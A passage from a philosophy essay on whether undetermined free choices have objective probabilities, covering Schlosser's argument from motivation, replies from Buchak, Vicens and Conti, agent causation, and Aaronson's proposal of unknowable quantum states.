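Buchak's criticism removes one argument that undetermined choices have odds. Schlosser offers another in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, and it does not rely on replays. It is a version of what Conti (2024), in *Against an Argument for Objective Probabilities of Undetermined Choices*, calls the argument from motivation.

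1. A free agent must be able to act for reasons.
2. In someone who can act for reasons, stronger reasons tend to have more influence on what the person does.
3. If the choice is undetermined, reasons cannot make it certain, so the only influence they can have is to make it more or less likely.
4. So undetermined choices have odds before the person makes them.

If Alice thinks she has much stronger reasons to be honest than to lie, her reasons should raise the chance of honesty much more than the chance of a lie. Schlosser accepts that people do not always follow their best reasons. Alice may judge that she ought to lie, perhaps to protect somebody, but tell the truth because of her upbringing. Still, both the judgement and the upbringing influenced her before she chose, and he cannot see what influencing an undetermined choice could mean except changing its odds.

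Ruth's case shows the appeal of thinking that undetermined choices have odds. If her choice had none, it would be hard to say what difference Tom's help last year made to it.

Vicens (2015), in *Objective Probabilities of Free Choice*, doubts that choices have particular odds. People believe they do partly because reasons seem to have definite strengths, and partly because odds would fit reasons into the causal order that science describes. Vicens argues that neither introspection nor the philosophy of causation supports this belief. The point about introspection is easy to accept, because although Alice may feel that honesty has the better case, nobody feels the difference between a 70 and a 72 percent inclination to tell the truth.

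Schlosser replies that he does not need exact numbers. A chance might be "about 0.7", or just higher than the chance of the alternative. He thinks van Inwagen's worry is equally strong in that case, so Buchak's objection achieves little, because it shows only that the share of lies might not settle on an exact number.

He is right that vague odds do not obviously give Alice more control, but they do affect the newer rollback argument. Suppose the laws and her reasons fix only that her chance of lying is between 0.2 and 0.4. This world is partly lawless, since her lying has no exact probability. Over endless replays, the share of lies could then keep changing within that range without settling on one value, and the state before her choice would no longer determine whether she lied in 2,500 or 3,500 of 10,000 replays. Even Buchak's swinging series would fit a chance fixed only as between 1/11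 and 10/11. Vague odds therefore leave van Inwagen's worry in place, but they weaken the laws' constraint on the whole series.

Conti thinks the argument from motivation is unsound for a different reason, namely that one of its premises conflicts with the widely accepted principle that an event's chance now equals its earlier chance given everything that has happened since. Lewis's example of a walker in a labyrinth illustrates this principle.

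That rule alone makes it doubtful that odds closely track the strength of a person's reasons. Alice's reasons may stay equally strong for a minute while chance events in her brain raise her odds of lying from 0.3 to 0.9. Schlosser claims only that reasons *tend* to influence choices in proportion to their strength, so he can allow for this. But a looser tendency gives less support to the claim that every undetermined choice has odds.

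He also admits that agent causation offers a credible way to deny that odds rule out freedom. If Alice herself has the power to settle whether she tells the truth, her telling it is not just good luck, whatever the odds were. But he objects that the theory simply declares her power to be a kind of control. Not every cause controls what it brings about, and the theory doesn't explain why this one does.

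### What physics would have to allow

Libertarians such as Kane and Balaguer, who can accept odds for choices, require the least from physics. They need undetermined events in the brain whose effects do not average out before a person decides. Collapse theories and the standard account of quantum mechanics include undetermined events, but Bohmian mechanics and the many-worlds view do not. Balaguer also needs the odds in a torn decision to be close to even, which only brain research could establish.

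O'Connor's account also requires quantum odds, and some reason why agents' choices conform to them. Compatibilist accounts require only that the laws of physics allow brains to work reliably.

Libertarians who deny that choices have odds need laws of nature that leave choices without them. Buchak thinks that the laws of physics may do this, though she says she doesn't know enough physics to discuss the matter fully. She relies on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who points out that the Born rule gives conditional odds, such as a photon's chance of passing a filter if a physicist makes the measurement. Hájek argues that quantum mechanics gives no chance that the physicist will make it. Buchak acknowledges that his view is controversial.

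Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of a noise that distracts Alice, and she has a 0.4 chance of lying if she hears it and a 0.2 chance if she does not. Her overall chance of lying is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Anyone who denies that she has an overall chance must therefore deny at least one of the other three chances. So if ordinary events such as noises have odds, a choice with no overall odds must also lack odds given the noise, or given its absence.

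If Alice's choice consists of microscopic events in her brain, quantum mechanics gives odds for those events whenever something measures them. Buchak sees two ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to say that a choice is free only if nothing measures the events that make it up, but it is unclear why measurement should matter to freedom. The other is to deny that choices are microscopic events of the kind physics studies, as believers in agent causation do. Collapse theories make the problem harder because they give odds for every collapse, whether or not anyone measures anything, so a world that obeyed such a theory in every detail would have no choices without odds.

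#### Aaronson's unknown quantum states

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that an undetermined event need not be random in the way that a Geiger counter's clicks are. Physicists cannot predict a click but know the odds exactly, and Aaronson thinks this kind of unpredictability is no more promising for freedom than determinism. He is interested in events whose odds nobody could know even in principle, an extreme form of Knight's uncertainty. His proposal makes room for such events without changing the equations of quantum mechanics.

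Events without odds could arise from particles whose quantum state nobody can know. If no law or record gives even a probability for a photon's angle of polarisation, none gives a probability that the photon will pass a polarising filter. Aaronson suggests that some particles may have carried states of this kind since the beginning of the universe, and that the brain may amplify their effects until they influence a decision. The laws of physics could still be deterministic, because the uncertainty would lie in the starting state. Bohmian mechanics also places the uncertainty there, but it gives a probability distribution for the starting positions.

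Aaronson accepts, following Hoefer, that if the laws link the starting state to Alice's choice, one can say that her choice helps to settle what that state was. He thinks this strange consequence is harmless as long as the facts settled this way are microscopic and have left no trace that anyone could have read beforehand.

He offers this kind of unpredictability as a condition for free will, not as free will itself. He is right to stop there, because a lack of odds doesn't give anyone control. The mass on Norton's dome has no odds for when it will leave, and it doesn't choose when to leave. *A New Role for Rollbacks* makes a similar point about the view that only events cause actions. If Alice's wants and beliefs leave her choice open, removing the odds adds nothing that could settle it. The paper argues that missing odds help only agent causation, because on that view they leave the agent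 a choice to settle.

Aaronson's proposal also depends on facts about the brain that nobody has established. The unknown states would have to survive until they reached the brain, and their effects would have to be large enough to change what a person does. One advantage of the proposal is that evidence could count against it. Under quantum mechanics, no machine can copy an unknown quantum state exactly, so a scanner might never capture everything that matters in a brain. But if a machine could record enough of Alice's brain, without harming her, to give accurate odds for her later choices, then those choices would not depend on states that nobody could know.
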